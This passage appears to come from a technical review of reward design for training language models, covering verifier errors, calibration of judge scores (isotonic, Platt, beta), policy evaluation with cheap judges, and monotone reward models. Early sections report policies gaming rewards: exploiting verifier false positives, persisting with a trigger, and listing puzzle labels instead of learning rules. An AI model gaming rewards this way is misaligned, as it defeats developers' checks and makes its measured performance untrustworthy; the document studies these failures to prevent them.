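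*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it doesn't examine which errors cause which outcomes. The other experiments suggest that the kind of error matters more than the overall error rate.

Giving passing and failing answers separate reward ranges makes an exploitable false positive worse. Under HERO, a gamed answer that passes gets at least 0.95, even if the reward model scores it lowest in the group, while an honest answer that fails gets at most 0.05. The reward model can lower the gamed answer's reward by only 0.1 within the passing class.

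Developers can check for this problem before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded. Correcting the errors during training takes more work. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues had to use the perfect verifier on every second step to prevent a collapse, and the policy kept producing the trigger even then.

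### Unequal tests and worthless reasoning

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can rank programs in the wrong order if it counts tests of unequal importance equally. Suppose a task requires two functions, with ten tests for reading a file and two for calculating the result. One program reads the file perfectly but never calculates anything, so it passes ten of the twelve tests. Another passes half the reading tests and both calculation tests, so it passes seven. The first program ranks higher by test count. Averaging the pass rates of the two functions reverses the ranking, because the first program scores 50% and the second scores 75%.

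*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of average so that a function doesn't count for more just because it has more tests. It also gives the final answer the largest weight, so a correct answer in a valid format always outscores an incorrect one. With this method, someone still has to decide how important each function is.

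A correct final answer can also come from a guess or from two errors that cancel out. *G3PO* (2026) notes that rewarding outcomes can reinforce such flawed reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of logic puzzles in which the verifier checked only the predicted labels. One policy learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

These answers should outrank a careful solution with a small slip only if the result is all that matters. If the policy is supposed to learn a method that works on new problems, the verifier needs to check more than the result. *Veri-R1* (2025), which trains models to check factual claims, also measures how much of the necessary evidence the model found. It uses a threshold of 50% to identify correct verdicts that probably came from a shortcut.

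*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar correction for answers that follow every checkable instruction but are otherwise poor. The correction penalises an answer that passes the verifier if its reward-model score is below a threshold set for each prompt. The threshold that worked best was the average score of eight answers from a stronger model. This makes the reward for passing answers depend partly on the reward model, so a policy that learns to exploit that model can also avoid the penalty.

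## Mapping a grader's scores to human or verified outcomes

The methods so far adjust the scores of particular answers to fit a known order. A calibration map instead converts any raw score from the grader into an expected outcome, with the constraint that a higher score never predicts a worse outcome. Fitting the map requires a sample of answers that each have a raw score and a trusted outcome, called a label.

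If S is the raw score, Y the outcome and f the map, then f is calibrated when

E[Y | f(S) = v] = v for every value v that the map produces.

If a map from grader scores to probabilities is calibrated, 70% of the answers it puts at 0.7 should be correct. The calibration error is the typical size of the gap between the predicted probability and the fraction of answers that are correct. If 60% of all answers are correct, a map that gives every answer 0.6 has no calibration error, but it can't help anyone choose between them.

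*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) contains a clear case of poor calibration in Jev, a model that estimates the probability that a sentence in a radiology report is wrong. Jev put 12,377 of 19,513 test sentences in the lowest tenth of the scale, with an average probability of 0.4%, but 16.7% of them were wrong. Adding about 16 points to each of these probabilities would lower the mean squared error over all the sentences from 0.124 to 0.107, but it would not show which of these low-scored sentences are wrong.

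### Isotonic calibration and its alternatives

Isotonic calibration sorts the labelled answers by raw score and applies the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to their outcomes. The example below uses ten answers, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Raw score | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
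| Calibrated score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each calibrated score is the share of correct answers in its block, so the map is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers. It will do worse on new answers, because it gives a calibrated score of 1 to every answer with a raw score of 0.85 or more, based on four labels.

Platt scaling instead assumes the form of curve that Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted to their judge's raw probabilities p:

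q = σ(a · logit(p) + b).

Beta calibration adds a third number:

q = σ(a · log p + b · log(1 − p) + c).

Setting b = −a gives Platt scaling again. When a and b are fitted separately, the correction can differ at the two ends of the scale, which suits a judge that is overconfident when it approves an answer but not when it rejects one. The curve never falls if a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0. The oldest alternative divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the average outcome in its bin.

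| Method | Assumption about the true map | Numbers to estimate | New ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | A straight line in log-odds | 2 | None |
| Beta calibration | A curve with its own slope near 0 and near 1 | 3 | None |
| Histogram bins | Constant within each bin | One per bin | Throughout each bin |
| Isotonic calibration | Never falls | One per block | Throughout each block |

Binning needs many labels because each average uses only the labels in its own bin. With 200 labels in ten equal bins and a success rate near 50%, each average has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so neighbouring bins often come out in the wrong order. Isotonic calibration merges the bins that are out of order. Platt scaling needs the fewest labels because it uses all of them to estimate just two parameters, but if the true map has a plateau or a jump, its curve won't fit however many labels there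 are.

The Jev study fitted a logistic curve and an isotonic map to 9,562 sentences and tested them on 9,951 others. Neither map reverses the order of any two grader scores, so both made little difference to the chance that a wrong sentence gets a higher error score than a correct one. The isotonic map can turn different raw scores into the same calibrated score. These ties matter when a system has to pick the best of several answers, but the system can break them with the raw scores.

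### When the true map is not monotone

A grader sometimes gives its highest scores to answers that are impressive but wrong. Suppose it uses three scores equally often, and answers with the low, middle and high scores are correct 20%, 80% and 50% of the time, respectively. With plenty of labels, isotonic calibration maps these scores to 0.2, 0.65 and 0.65, respectively. This map is still calibrated, because 65% of the answers it maps to 0.65 are correct.

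This works whatever the shape of the true map, because each block's value is the average outcome in that block. The remaining calibration error comes from estimating those averages. Where the true map rises gradually, a block contains about n^(2/3) of the n labels, and an average of that many outcomes has an error of about n^(−1/3). Where the true map falls, the blocks are larger, so their averages are more precise. Under mild conditions, the calibration error therefore shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3) whether or not the true map is monotone, so eight times as many labels halve it.

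The map can no longer distinguish some answers. In the example, it can't rank the middle score above the high one, although answers with the middle score are much better. If the true map decreased across the whole range of scores, every answer would get the same calibrated score.

The guarantee also covers only answers like the labelled ones. A new policy that mostly writes impressive but wrong answers will get mostly high scores, and the map will predict a 65% success rate when the true rate is near 50%.

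### Estimating a policy's average quality

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a method for comparing policies that includes a check for this problem. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a more expensive grader labels a small share of them. A calibration map fitted to the labelled answers then estimates the missing labels.

In the one-stage version, the map is an isotonic fit of the labels on the judge's score. The two-stage version also uses the length of the answer, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality:

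1. Fit a smooth function of the judge's score and the answer's length that predicts the label.
2. Rank the answers by this prediction.
3. Apply isotonic regression to the labels along that ranking.

The final map is monotone in the prediction from step 1, but not necessarily in the judge's score. A long answer that the judge scored 8 can get a lower calibrated score than a short answer scored 7, which cannot happen with the one-stage version. Isotonic regression preserves the mean, so the average calibrated score of the labelled answers still equals their average label.

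A policy's estimated value is the average calibrated score of its answers plus a correction:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − f₋ⱼ(Sⱼ)).

The first sum runs over all n answers and the second over the m labelled ones. The map f₋ⱼ is fitted without answer j or the others in its group, so the second term measures the map's average error on answers it wasn't fitted on. If the average calibrated score is 0.74 and the map overrates those answers by 0.02 on average, the estimate is 0.72.

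### Uncertainty in the map

An ordinary confidence interval for the average treats the map as exact. With few labels, the map is the larger source of error:

total variance = variance from the choice of prompts + variance from fitting the map.

In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment with 1,000 prompts, 5% of them labeled, the map accounted for about 90% of the variance, so more judge scores would hardly have helped. They address this by bootstrapping over prompts and refitting the map 2,000 times. The bootstrap fails for single points on an isotonic curve, but they estimate an average over many points, and they rely on simulation rather than a proof to justify using it here.

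| Method | 95% intervals that contained the reference value |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, map treated as exact | 15% to 52% |
| Calibrated scores, map refitted with groups of labels left out | 70% to 89% |
| Calibrated scores, bootstrap and correction | 93% to 99% |

The intervals from raw scores failed every time because they were narrow and centred on the wrong value. Collecting more raw scores would have made them narrower still.

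### Auditing each policy

The correction term can't reveal a bias that affects only one policy if all the labels come from another. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend labelling 50 to 200 answers from each new policy and testing whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator should refit the map for that policy or decline to report a value for it.

Suppose the differences between labels and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and an audit tests four policies with a 5% chance of any false alarm. The audit will usually detect a bias of 0.09 or more with 50 labels, and about 0.05 or more with 200. Smaller biases can go undetected and still reverse the order of two similar policies.

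The audit also checks only the average. A map that overrates short answers and underrates long ones can pass if the two errors cancel. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the test within bands of scores, which takes more labels.

### The test with five policies

The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. Four of the five policies were ordinary:

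- Llama 3.3 70B
- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B

The fifth was a model that wrote deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap model's scores can be mapped to an expensive model's, but not whether either model agrees with people. It also wouldn't reveal any bias that the two OpenAI models share.

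| Scores | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error in a policy's value (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| One-stage map | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Two-stage map with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

These are averages over samples of 500 to about 5,000 prompts, with 5% to 100% of them labeled. The one-stage map cut the error by almost three quarters but barely improved the ranking. Adding length improved the ranking but slightly increased the error.

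Mapping scores to outcomes can change which of two policies has the higher average, even if the map never reverses the order of two answers, because it can change the gaps between scores. Suppose one policy always gets a 6, and another gets a 3 half the time and an 8 the other half. The first has the higher average score, 6 to 5.5. If scores of 3, 6 and 8 correspond to success rates of 30%, 50% and 90%, the second has the higher average success rate, 60% to 50%.

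At its best, the two-stage map put 99% of pairs in the right order, using all the prompts with 5% of them labeled. This took about 250 labels, because one policy's labels were used for all five. It cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 label everything. Auditing the other four policies would add $0.44 to $1.76 at the same price per label.

The ranking figures make every method look better than it is, because four of the ten pairs formed by the five policies include the deliberately bad policy. If the raw judge and the two-stage map both ranked those four correctly every time, the raw judge was about 85% accurate on the other six and the two-stage map about 91%. One of those six pairs compares a model with itself under a different seed, so its order doesn't matter in practice.

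Three of the new policies passed the audit. The unhelpful one failed, with a calibrated value 0.31 too high. It still ranked last, so the order of the policies was right despite this large error. The error and coverage figures exclude this policy, so they apply only where the mapping from scores to outcomes still holds. In a separate test on programming tasks, a model that judged its own answers also failed the audit, by 0.065.

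### Labels with a different success rate

Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with an older one that reduces the judge's scores to approvals and rejections. If the judge approves a share p of bad answers and rejects a share q of good ones, the older method estimates the true success rate as

(approval rate − p)/(1 − p − q).

On 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, the denominator averaged 0.41, so dividing by it multiplied any error in the numerator by almost 2.5. The typical error was 0.061, compared with 0.004 for the calibration map.

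The result changed when the labelled sample had a different success rate from the test data. The test success rate was 51%, and the calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low when 30% of the labelled sample were successes and 0.14 too high when 70% were. The older method's average bias stayed below 0.007.

By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an approved answer is good depends on the overall share of good answers. If a judge approves 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and half the answers are good, an approved answer has an 80% chance of being good. If only 30% are good, the chance falls to 63%, even though the judge's approval rates for good and bad answers are the same. A calibration map therefore depends on the success rate in the labelled sample used to fit it. Evaluators who deliberately label extra failures need to reweight them before fitting.

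### A monotone constraint that did not help

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate a new policy without generating any new answers. The standard approach reuses an old policy's answers and weights each one by how much more likely the new policy is to write it than the old policy was. A few answers usually get nearly all the weight.

They reduced this imbalance with isotonic fits that made the weights rise or fall steadily with the judge's score. For the policy with the changed system prompt, the effective sample size rose from 0.6% to 95% of the actual sample. But across all the policies, the method put only 47% of pairs in the right order, no better than guessing. Smoothing the weights could not make up for the unreliable probabilities behind them, or for having too few old answers of the kind that the new policies usually write.

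### Few labels and few distinct scores

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) advises against using isotonic calibration in practice. Li combined the votes of 38 to 174 judges on each of four benchmarks into one probability per pair of answers, then compared several calibration methods. Isotonic calibration reached a log loss of 0.001, the lowest possible with probabilities capped at 0.999. Li attributes this to memorisation, because the combined votes took few distinct values.

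That explanation is doubtful, because Li tested the maps on pairs not used to fit them, and a memorised map should do badly on new pairs. Another result suggests a different cause. On one benchmark, beta calibration of a simple majority vote raised accuracy from 70.4% to 100%. An increasing map can only move the cut-off between the two verdicts, so perfect accuracy requires either a vote that separates the cases perfectly or labels that are nearly all the same. The second is much more likely, and could happen if the better answer is always the positive case in the data. A flexible map would then learn to predict "positive" every time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about isotonic calibration, and it also weakens Li's main claim that calibrating a full panel beats keeping only the best judges.

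Having few distinct scores limits memorisation, because a judge with a five-point scale leaves isotonic calibration at most five values to fit. The fit is still unreliable for a score that is rare among the labels. If only five labelled answers got the top score and all five were correct, the map predicts 100% for that score, but a true rate of 55% would also produce five correct answers out of five about one time in twenty. Scores with many distinct values have the same problem at the ends of the scale, where small blocks of all-correct or all-wrong answers tend to form.

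A simple fix is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one to each block. A block with five correct out of five then becomes six out of seven, or 86%. This changes the rates of small blocks more than those of large ones, so the blocks may need pooling again.

### Panels of judges

With several judges, one option is to calibrate each judge separately before combining their scores. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) does this by fitting an isotonic map for each judge within each dataset, to remove differences in strictness. This assumes that no judge does worse than chance. Li points out that a judge picking the better answer only 30% of the time is as informative as one picking it 70% of the time, if we reverse its verdicts. An isotonic map can't reverse them, so it gives both verdicts the same value. Platt scaling can reverse them by fitting a negative slope.

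Another option is to combine the scores first and then calibrate the result. The most flexible method is a table with an entry for every combination of verdicts, which can capture interactions such as two judges being reliable only when they agree. But seven judges who can each answer "A", "B" or "tie" produce 2,187 combinations, and a few hundred labels will leave most of them with no data.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared tables with simpler combinations, several of which end with an isotonic fit, using seven judges, four benchmarks and 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

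| Benchmark | Labels for fitting | Error with a table | Error with a simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.0251 | 0.0225 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.2031 | 0.1857 |
| SummEval | 800 | 0.0454 | 0.0435 |
| Arena100K | 400 | 0.2331 | 0.2324 |

On Arena100K, which contains people's choices between chatbots, neither method did much better than predicting 50% for every pair, which gives an error of 0.25. This was because the judges' verdicts contained little information about those choices.

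The table performed best on artificial data that Zhu and colleagues built so that the outcome depended jointly on six judges' verdicts. Its error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with 1,024. By 512 labels, the labeled data included every combination of verdicts that appeared in the test.

### Compressed scores

Calibration often shrinks the differences between the evaluated models. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten models on patient records from a large public hospital in South Africa. Three of the ten also served as a jury, which scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on accuracy and three other measures. The jury was about one point stricter than the expert doctors.

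To correct this, Bassett and colleagues used 300 expert scores of models' diagnoses and 30 expert scores of diagnoses made on the wards. They fitted a separate isotonic map for each juror and each measure. The correction removed the average difference from the experts, but the spread between the best and worst performers shrank from 29% to 13%.

Bassett and colleagues attribute the smaller spread to the maps raising every score while the maximum stayed at 5. Noise in the jury's scores would also shrink the spread. If the quality of diagnoses and the jury's errors both have a standard deviation of one point, the best prediction of quality rises only half a point for each point of score, because a high score is partly luck. Two models whose average quality differs by 0.4 points would then appear to differ by 0.2 after calibration, even though the raw averages had the gap right. A separate audit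 of each model would detect this, but the 300 expert scores covered 23 models, about 13 each.

The experts' scores were noisy too. A second panel of doctors rescored 30 diagnoses, and its accuracy scores correlated at only 0.40 with the first panel's. The jury's scores correlated at 0.68 with the first panel's. The second panel saw less information about each case than the first, which may explain part of the disagreement. Random errors in the labels don't bias the map, but they increase the number of labels needed to fit it.

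Quantile matching avoids the compression. It replaces a judge's score with the human score at the same percentile. If 70% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, a 4 becomes the human score at the 70th percentile. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested a version that updates after every label, along with 16 other methods, on five datasets with five-point scales. The table shows median results.

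| Method | Average distance from the human score | Distance between the two distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | 0.53 (31% better than raw) | 0.26 (28% better) |
| Causal Judge Evaluation | 0.55 (28% better) | 0.34 (6% better) |
| Isotonic calibration | 0.57 (26% better) | 0.40 (9% worse) |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 (20% better) | 0.41 (11% worse) |

The last column measures how far the scores would have to move, on average, to reproduce the distribution of human scores. Isotonic calibration does badly on this measure because it predicts average human scores, which vary less than individual ones.

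Matching the distribution of human ratings doesn't ensure that each answer gets the right score. Suppose a judge assigns scores at random, with the same frequencies as human raters. Quantile matching doesn't change these scores, because the distributions already match. Isotonic calibration, given enough labels, gives every answer nearly the same score, which is correct because the judge's scores carry no information about quality. Quantile matching suits a report on how many answers people would rate 1 or 2, but a reward or an estimate of average quality should target the expected outcome.

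### Choosing a method and a sample size

The number of labels a map needs depends on its use. About 170 labels are enough to estimate one policy's average to within 0.03 when prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. Calibrating scores for individual answers requires more. The next table gives the typical error, in percentage points, when half the answers are correct and the judge's scores carry no information. The figures come from the formula for isotonic regression on equally good items.

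| Labels | Isotonic calibration | Platt scaling | Same score for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 300 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The isotonic figures are nearly the same for a judge whose scores rise in step with the success rate from 0 to 100%. Platt scaling has less random error, but its curve may have the wrong shape. If the best possible Platt curve still differs from the true map by 5 points, isotonic calibration becomes more accurate at about 470 labels.

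A reasonable default is to use Platt scaling with fewer than a few hundred labels and isotonic calibration with more than a thousand. Between those sizes, the choice can be made by comparing both methods on a held-out sample. Beta calibration is worth adding to the comparison when the judge is less accurate at one end of the scale. The comparison should use squared error or log loss, because ranking accuracy hardly changes under any increasing map.

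Subasic and colleagues found that adding labels soon brings diminishing returns on five-point scales. For methods that fit all the labels at once, using ten times as many reduced the error by only 4.3%. A method that learns from one label at a time was 5% to 6% worse than its best point when stopped after 200 labels, and about 9% worse when stopped after 100. None of the methods worked well on a benchmark where every item has its own scoring criteria, so it is better to fit a separate map for each task or criterion than to pool labels across them.

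Choosing among several judges or methods uses some of the labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of the labels to rank the judges, half to fit the maps and a quarter to make the final choice. With 400 labels, that leaves 200 for fitting, which favours simpler maps.

The labelled answers should be a random sample of the answers that the map will score. If a new policy's scores fall outside the labelled range, an isotonic map repeats its first or last value. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign when more than 5% of the scores fall outside that range. They also recommend periodically repeating the audit on fresh labels, since the relation between a judge's scores and the outcomes can drift, especially fast while a policy is training on those scores.

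## Models that are monotone by construction

A calibration map converts one score, but a reward often combines several, such as marks on rubric items or scores from different judges. The combined reward should not fall when one of these rises and the others stay the same. Some kinds of model satisfy this rule whatever their training data, but their inputs must be numbers for which we know whether a higher value should raise or lower the reward. Raw text is not such an input, so in a reward model the monotone part has to come last, after other models have turned the text into scores.

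As an example, suppose one judge marks accuracy (x₁) and another marks clarity (x₂), each from 0 to 2. Trusted labels show that an answer needs some of both:

| Marks (x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These scores respect the componentwise order, so a monotone model should be able to fit them.

### Non-negative weights

A neural network repeatedly computes weighted sums and passes each one through a fixed curve, the activation function. If no weight is negative and the activation function never falls, raising an input can't lower the output. This holds for all inputs, including those unlike any in the training data.

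The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With non-negative weights, ReLU networks can produce only convex functions, whose slopes never decrease. The marks (1, 1) lie halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a convex function's value at a midpoint is at most the average of its values at the ends. If both ends score 0, (1, 1) can't score 1, however many layers the network has. Its best fit gives all three answers 1/3. These networks also can't represent diminishing returns. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, show that when such a network approximates √x between 0 and 1, its error is at least 1/8 somewhere.

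Threshold units, which output 0 or 1, avoid this problem if the network has enough layers. An argument from Mikulincer and Reichman shows that a single hidden layer can't fit the example. Any unit that is on at (1, 1) is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), depending on which input has the larger weight, so at least one of those answers must score above 0. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers can fit any monotone dataset, but some monotone functions need exponentially more units when the weights can't be negative.

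Threshold units are hard to train because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Older monotone networks used smooth S-shaped activations instead, but these also become nearly flat at both ends. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that four layers are also enough with ReLU if it alternates with its mirror image, which replaces positive numbers with zero. Two hidden layers of this kind fit the example:

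f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, min(x₁, 1) + min(x₂, 1) − 1).

The first layer caps each mark at 1, and the second counts only what their sum has above 1.

In practice, Sartor and colleagues let the weights take either sign. Positive weights multiply σ(x) and negative weights multiply σ(−x), where σ is the activation. Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises with x. On five standard datasets, this design matched or beat eight other monotone methods. The methods differed by less than two percentage points in predicting loan defaults, but their accuracy on heart disease ranged from 75% to 94%. The comparison didn't include an unconstrained neural network, so it doesn't show how the constraint affects accuracy.

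### Min-max networks, lattices and integrals

A min-max network computes groups of weighted sums with non-negative weights, takes the highest sum in each group, and outputs the lowest of these. With two groups of one sum each, it can output min(x₁, x₂), which fits the example exactly. The network is guaranteed to be monotone over all inputs. Training can be slow because each example adjusts only the sum that determines its output.

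A lattice is a look-up table that stores a value for each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. With corners at 0 and 2, the example needs four entries: 4 for the corner (2, 2) and 0 for the others. Interpolation gives x₁x₂, which is 1 at (1, 1). The function is monotone across the whole table if no entry is lower than its neighbour with a smaller mark. Inputs outside the table usually get the value at its edge. In a calibrated lattice, each input first passes through its own increasing curve, which can stretch or compress its scale. The drawback is size, since a table for 20 rubric items with two grid values each needs about a million entries. Deep lattice networks reduce this by combining many small tables.

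Another approach is to learn a slope that is never negative and integrate it:

f(x₁, x₂) = c(x₂) + ∫₀^x₁ g(t, x₂) dt, with g ≥ 0.

Both c and g can be ordinary neural networks, as long as the output of g is never negative. Setting g = x₂ and c = 0 gives x₁x₂ again. The model is guaranteed to be monotone in x₁ over its whole range, but not in x₂ unless c and g are also monotone in x₂. Software approximates the integral numerically, which can cause small violations of monotonicity.

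### Boosted trees

A boosted-tree model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. XGBoost, a widely used library, rejects any split that would give the side with higher values of a constrained input a lower prediction. In later splits, it keeps predictions on the low side from rising above the midpoint between the two sides' predictions, and those on the high side from falling below it. Each tree is therefore monotone in that input, and so is their sum.

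The midpoint rule is stricter than monotonicity requires. In the example, splitting on accuracy gives averages of 0 and 0.5, so the limit is 0.25. Splitting the high side on clarity should then give (2, 0) a score of 0, but the limit raises it to 0.25. Later trees can't close the 0.25 gap between (0, 0) and (2, 0), because no tree's output may fall as accuracy rises. At best, they can move the two scores to −0.125 and 0.125.

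### Penalties and certificates

Developers can instead train an ordinary network with a penalty for negative slopes at the training points. This is easy to implement and leaves the network flexible, but the output can still decrease between those points or far from them. To rule this out, a solver can search a whole region of inputs for a negative slope. If it finds one, developers increase the penalty and retrain. Once it finds none, the network is certified as monotone in that region, but Sartor and colleagues warn that the search can require too much computation to be practical.

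| Model | Fits the example | Score for (2, 2) | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, ReLU only | No | 0.67 | Everywhere |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU and its mirror image | Yes | 1 | Everywhere |
| Min-max network | Yes | 2 | Everywhere |
| Lattice | Yes | 4 | Everywhere in the table |
| Integral | Yes | 4 | Everywhere, for x₁ |
| Boosted trees | Nearly | 1 | Everywhere |
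| Penalty | Possible | Any | Near the training data, or in a certified region |

The models that fit the example exactly give scores that differ by a factor of four for an answer with full marks. Monotonicity requires only that this answer score at least 1, so how far above 1 it scores depends on the model's design. A reward designer therefore needs labelled answers near the top of the scale.

### The Isotonic Layer at LinkedIn

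Recommender systems already use monotone components on a large scale. *Isotonic Layer* (Cheng, Tao et al., 2026) describes one that LinkedIn uses to predict whether people will click on, like or share a post. The layer divides the range of the model's raw score into narrow buckets and learns a non-negative slope for each. It then adds up the slopes from the bottom of the range to the current score and converts the total to a probability. Unlike the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, the layer can be trained together with the rest of the network.

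The slopes can also depend on context, such as the type of device or a post's position in the feed. Each context then has its own non-decreasing curve, but a higher raw score in one context can still map to a lower probability than a lower score in another. For a reward model, the context could be the judge or the type of task, which would correct for differences in strictness without a separate calibration model for each.

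In one live test, the layer raised three measures of user activity and content quality by 0.17% to 0.36%. In another, LinkedIn used the layer during training to separate a post's relevance from its position, then removed it before deployment. Weekly active subscribers rose by 0.63%. An earlier attempt with 12 separate isotonic regression models had flat or negative results.

These tests show that the layer works in production, but not that monotonicity is the reason. Cheng and colleagues point out that removing the constraint turns the layer into a general curve-fitter, but they report no test of that version. They credit the constraint for improvements of 1.5% and 1.9% in ranking accuracy on two tasks. However, a single non-decreasing curve applied to a fixed model's scores can't improve their ranking, so the improvement must come from something else, perhaps the separate curves for mobile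 and desktop users. The layer also handles only one score at a time, and the researchers leave constraints on several inputs to future work.

### Combining rubric items and judges

The simplest monotone combination is a weighted sum with fixed, non-negative weights. But rubrics often include penalties, and the combined score should fall as the mark on a penalty rises. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 21.9% of 75,251 generated rubric items had negative weights. *MetaRubric* (2026) converts such items so that a higher mark always means a better answer. For example, a 0.8 for "contains an error" becomes a 0.2 for "contains no error".

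In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine scores for ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and protecting privacy. They found that rules whose scores were spread evenly over the scale agreed less with human preferences, so they set each rule's weight in proportion to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its scores, a measure of how evenly spread they are. These weights are positive and don't change between answers, so the weighted total is monotone in all ten scores. However, a rule that gives every answer the same score has zero entropy, so it gets the largest possible weight even though it is useless for comparing answers.

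A weighted sum with positive weights may not be monotone if the weights depend on the scores. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two criteria, each with a weight of 0.5, for a total of 0.6. If raising the second score to 0.4 also changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the total falls to 0.5. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that could have this problem, because it reads all the scores for a prompt and outputs one positive weight per criterion.

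Fan and colleagues' main method limits extreme scores rather than learning weights. It addresses the unequal influence of equally weighted criteria. With a small judge, Mistral-7B, answers that met a criterion scored about 22 points higher on average than answers that didn't, but this gap varied widely between criteria, and those with larger gaps had more influence. Equalising the gaps with the true labels made the rankings worse, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with small gaps. The method instead splits all the scores for each prompt into a low and a high group, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside these two medians to the nearer one.

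This is monotone for a fixed pair of medians, but the medians depend on the scores, so improving an answer can lower its reward. Suppose one answer scores (−19, 0, 10) on three criteria and another scores (0, 10, 10). The medians are 0 and 10, and the first answer's average is 3.3. If its second score rises from 0 to 2, the best split changes and the medians become −19 and 10. The −19 now counts in full, so the first answer's average falls to −2.3, while the other answer's average stays at 6.7.

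Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combined scores from ten judges, each with its own criterion. Their additive model fits a smooth curve to each judge's score and adds up the results. They also trained a small neural network, which performed about the same. They describe no monotonicity constraint on either model, so the combined score could fall when a judge's score rises. The target ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters.

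| Method | Measure | Simple average | New method | Monotone in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, entropy weights | Accuracy on safety comparisons | 85.5% | 88.5% | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues, limited scores | Groups ranked without any error | 75.3% | 77.2% | Only for fixed medians |
| Fan and colleagues, limited scores and learned weights | Groups ranked without any error (test data) | 75.8% | 81.7% | Not guaranteed |
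| Sprejer and colleagues, additive model | Share of variance explained | 0.498 | 0.575 | Not imposed |

Fan and colleagues also used the limited scores as a training reward for Mistral-7B. Its score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 when they trained on the raw scores.

None of the three papers compares a monotone combination with an otherwise identical unconstrained one, so their results don't show whether the constraint helps. The additive model would be the easiest to test, because the only change would be to require each of its ten curves to be non-decreasing. That constraint might well be wrong for some of the curves. For example, one judge scored conciseness, and raters may prefer short answers only up to a point.

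### How QMIX failed

QMIX, introduced by Rashid and colleagues in 2018, is a well-documented case of a monotone combination that was too restrictive. It trains several agents to earn a shared reward. Each agent learns a value for each of its own actions, and a mixing network with non-negative weights combines the chosen actions' values into an estimate for the team. The team's estimate never falls when one agent's value rises, so each agent can pick its own best action without a search over all the combinations. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations.

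In 2019, Son and colleagues tested QMIX on a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The agents tried all nine combinations equally often. Each cell shows the true payoff, then the value QMIX learned, rounded to a whole number.

| First agent | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 → −8 | −12 → −8 | −12 → −8 |
| B | −12 → −8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| C | −12 → −8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

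By these values, the agents should choose B or C, so they earn 0 instead of 8.

The first agent's best action is A if the second also plays A, and B or C otherwise. QMIX can't represent this, because it ranks each agent's actions the same way whatever the other agent does. Against a partner who chooses at random, A earns −5.3 on average and B and C each earn −4, so A ends up last. Isotonic regression with that ranking pools the first row and column at (8 − 4 × 12)/5 = −8, which matches what QMIX learned.

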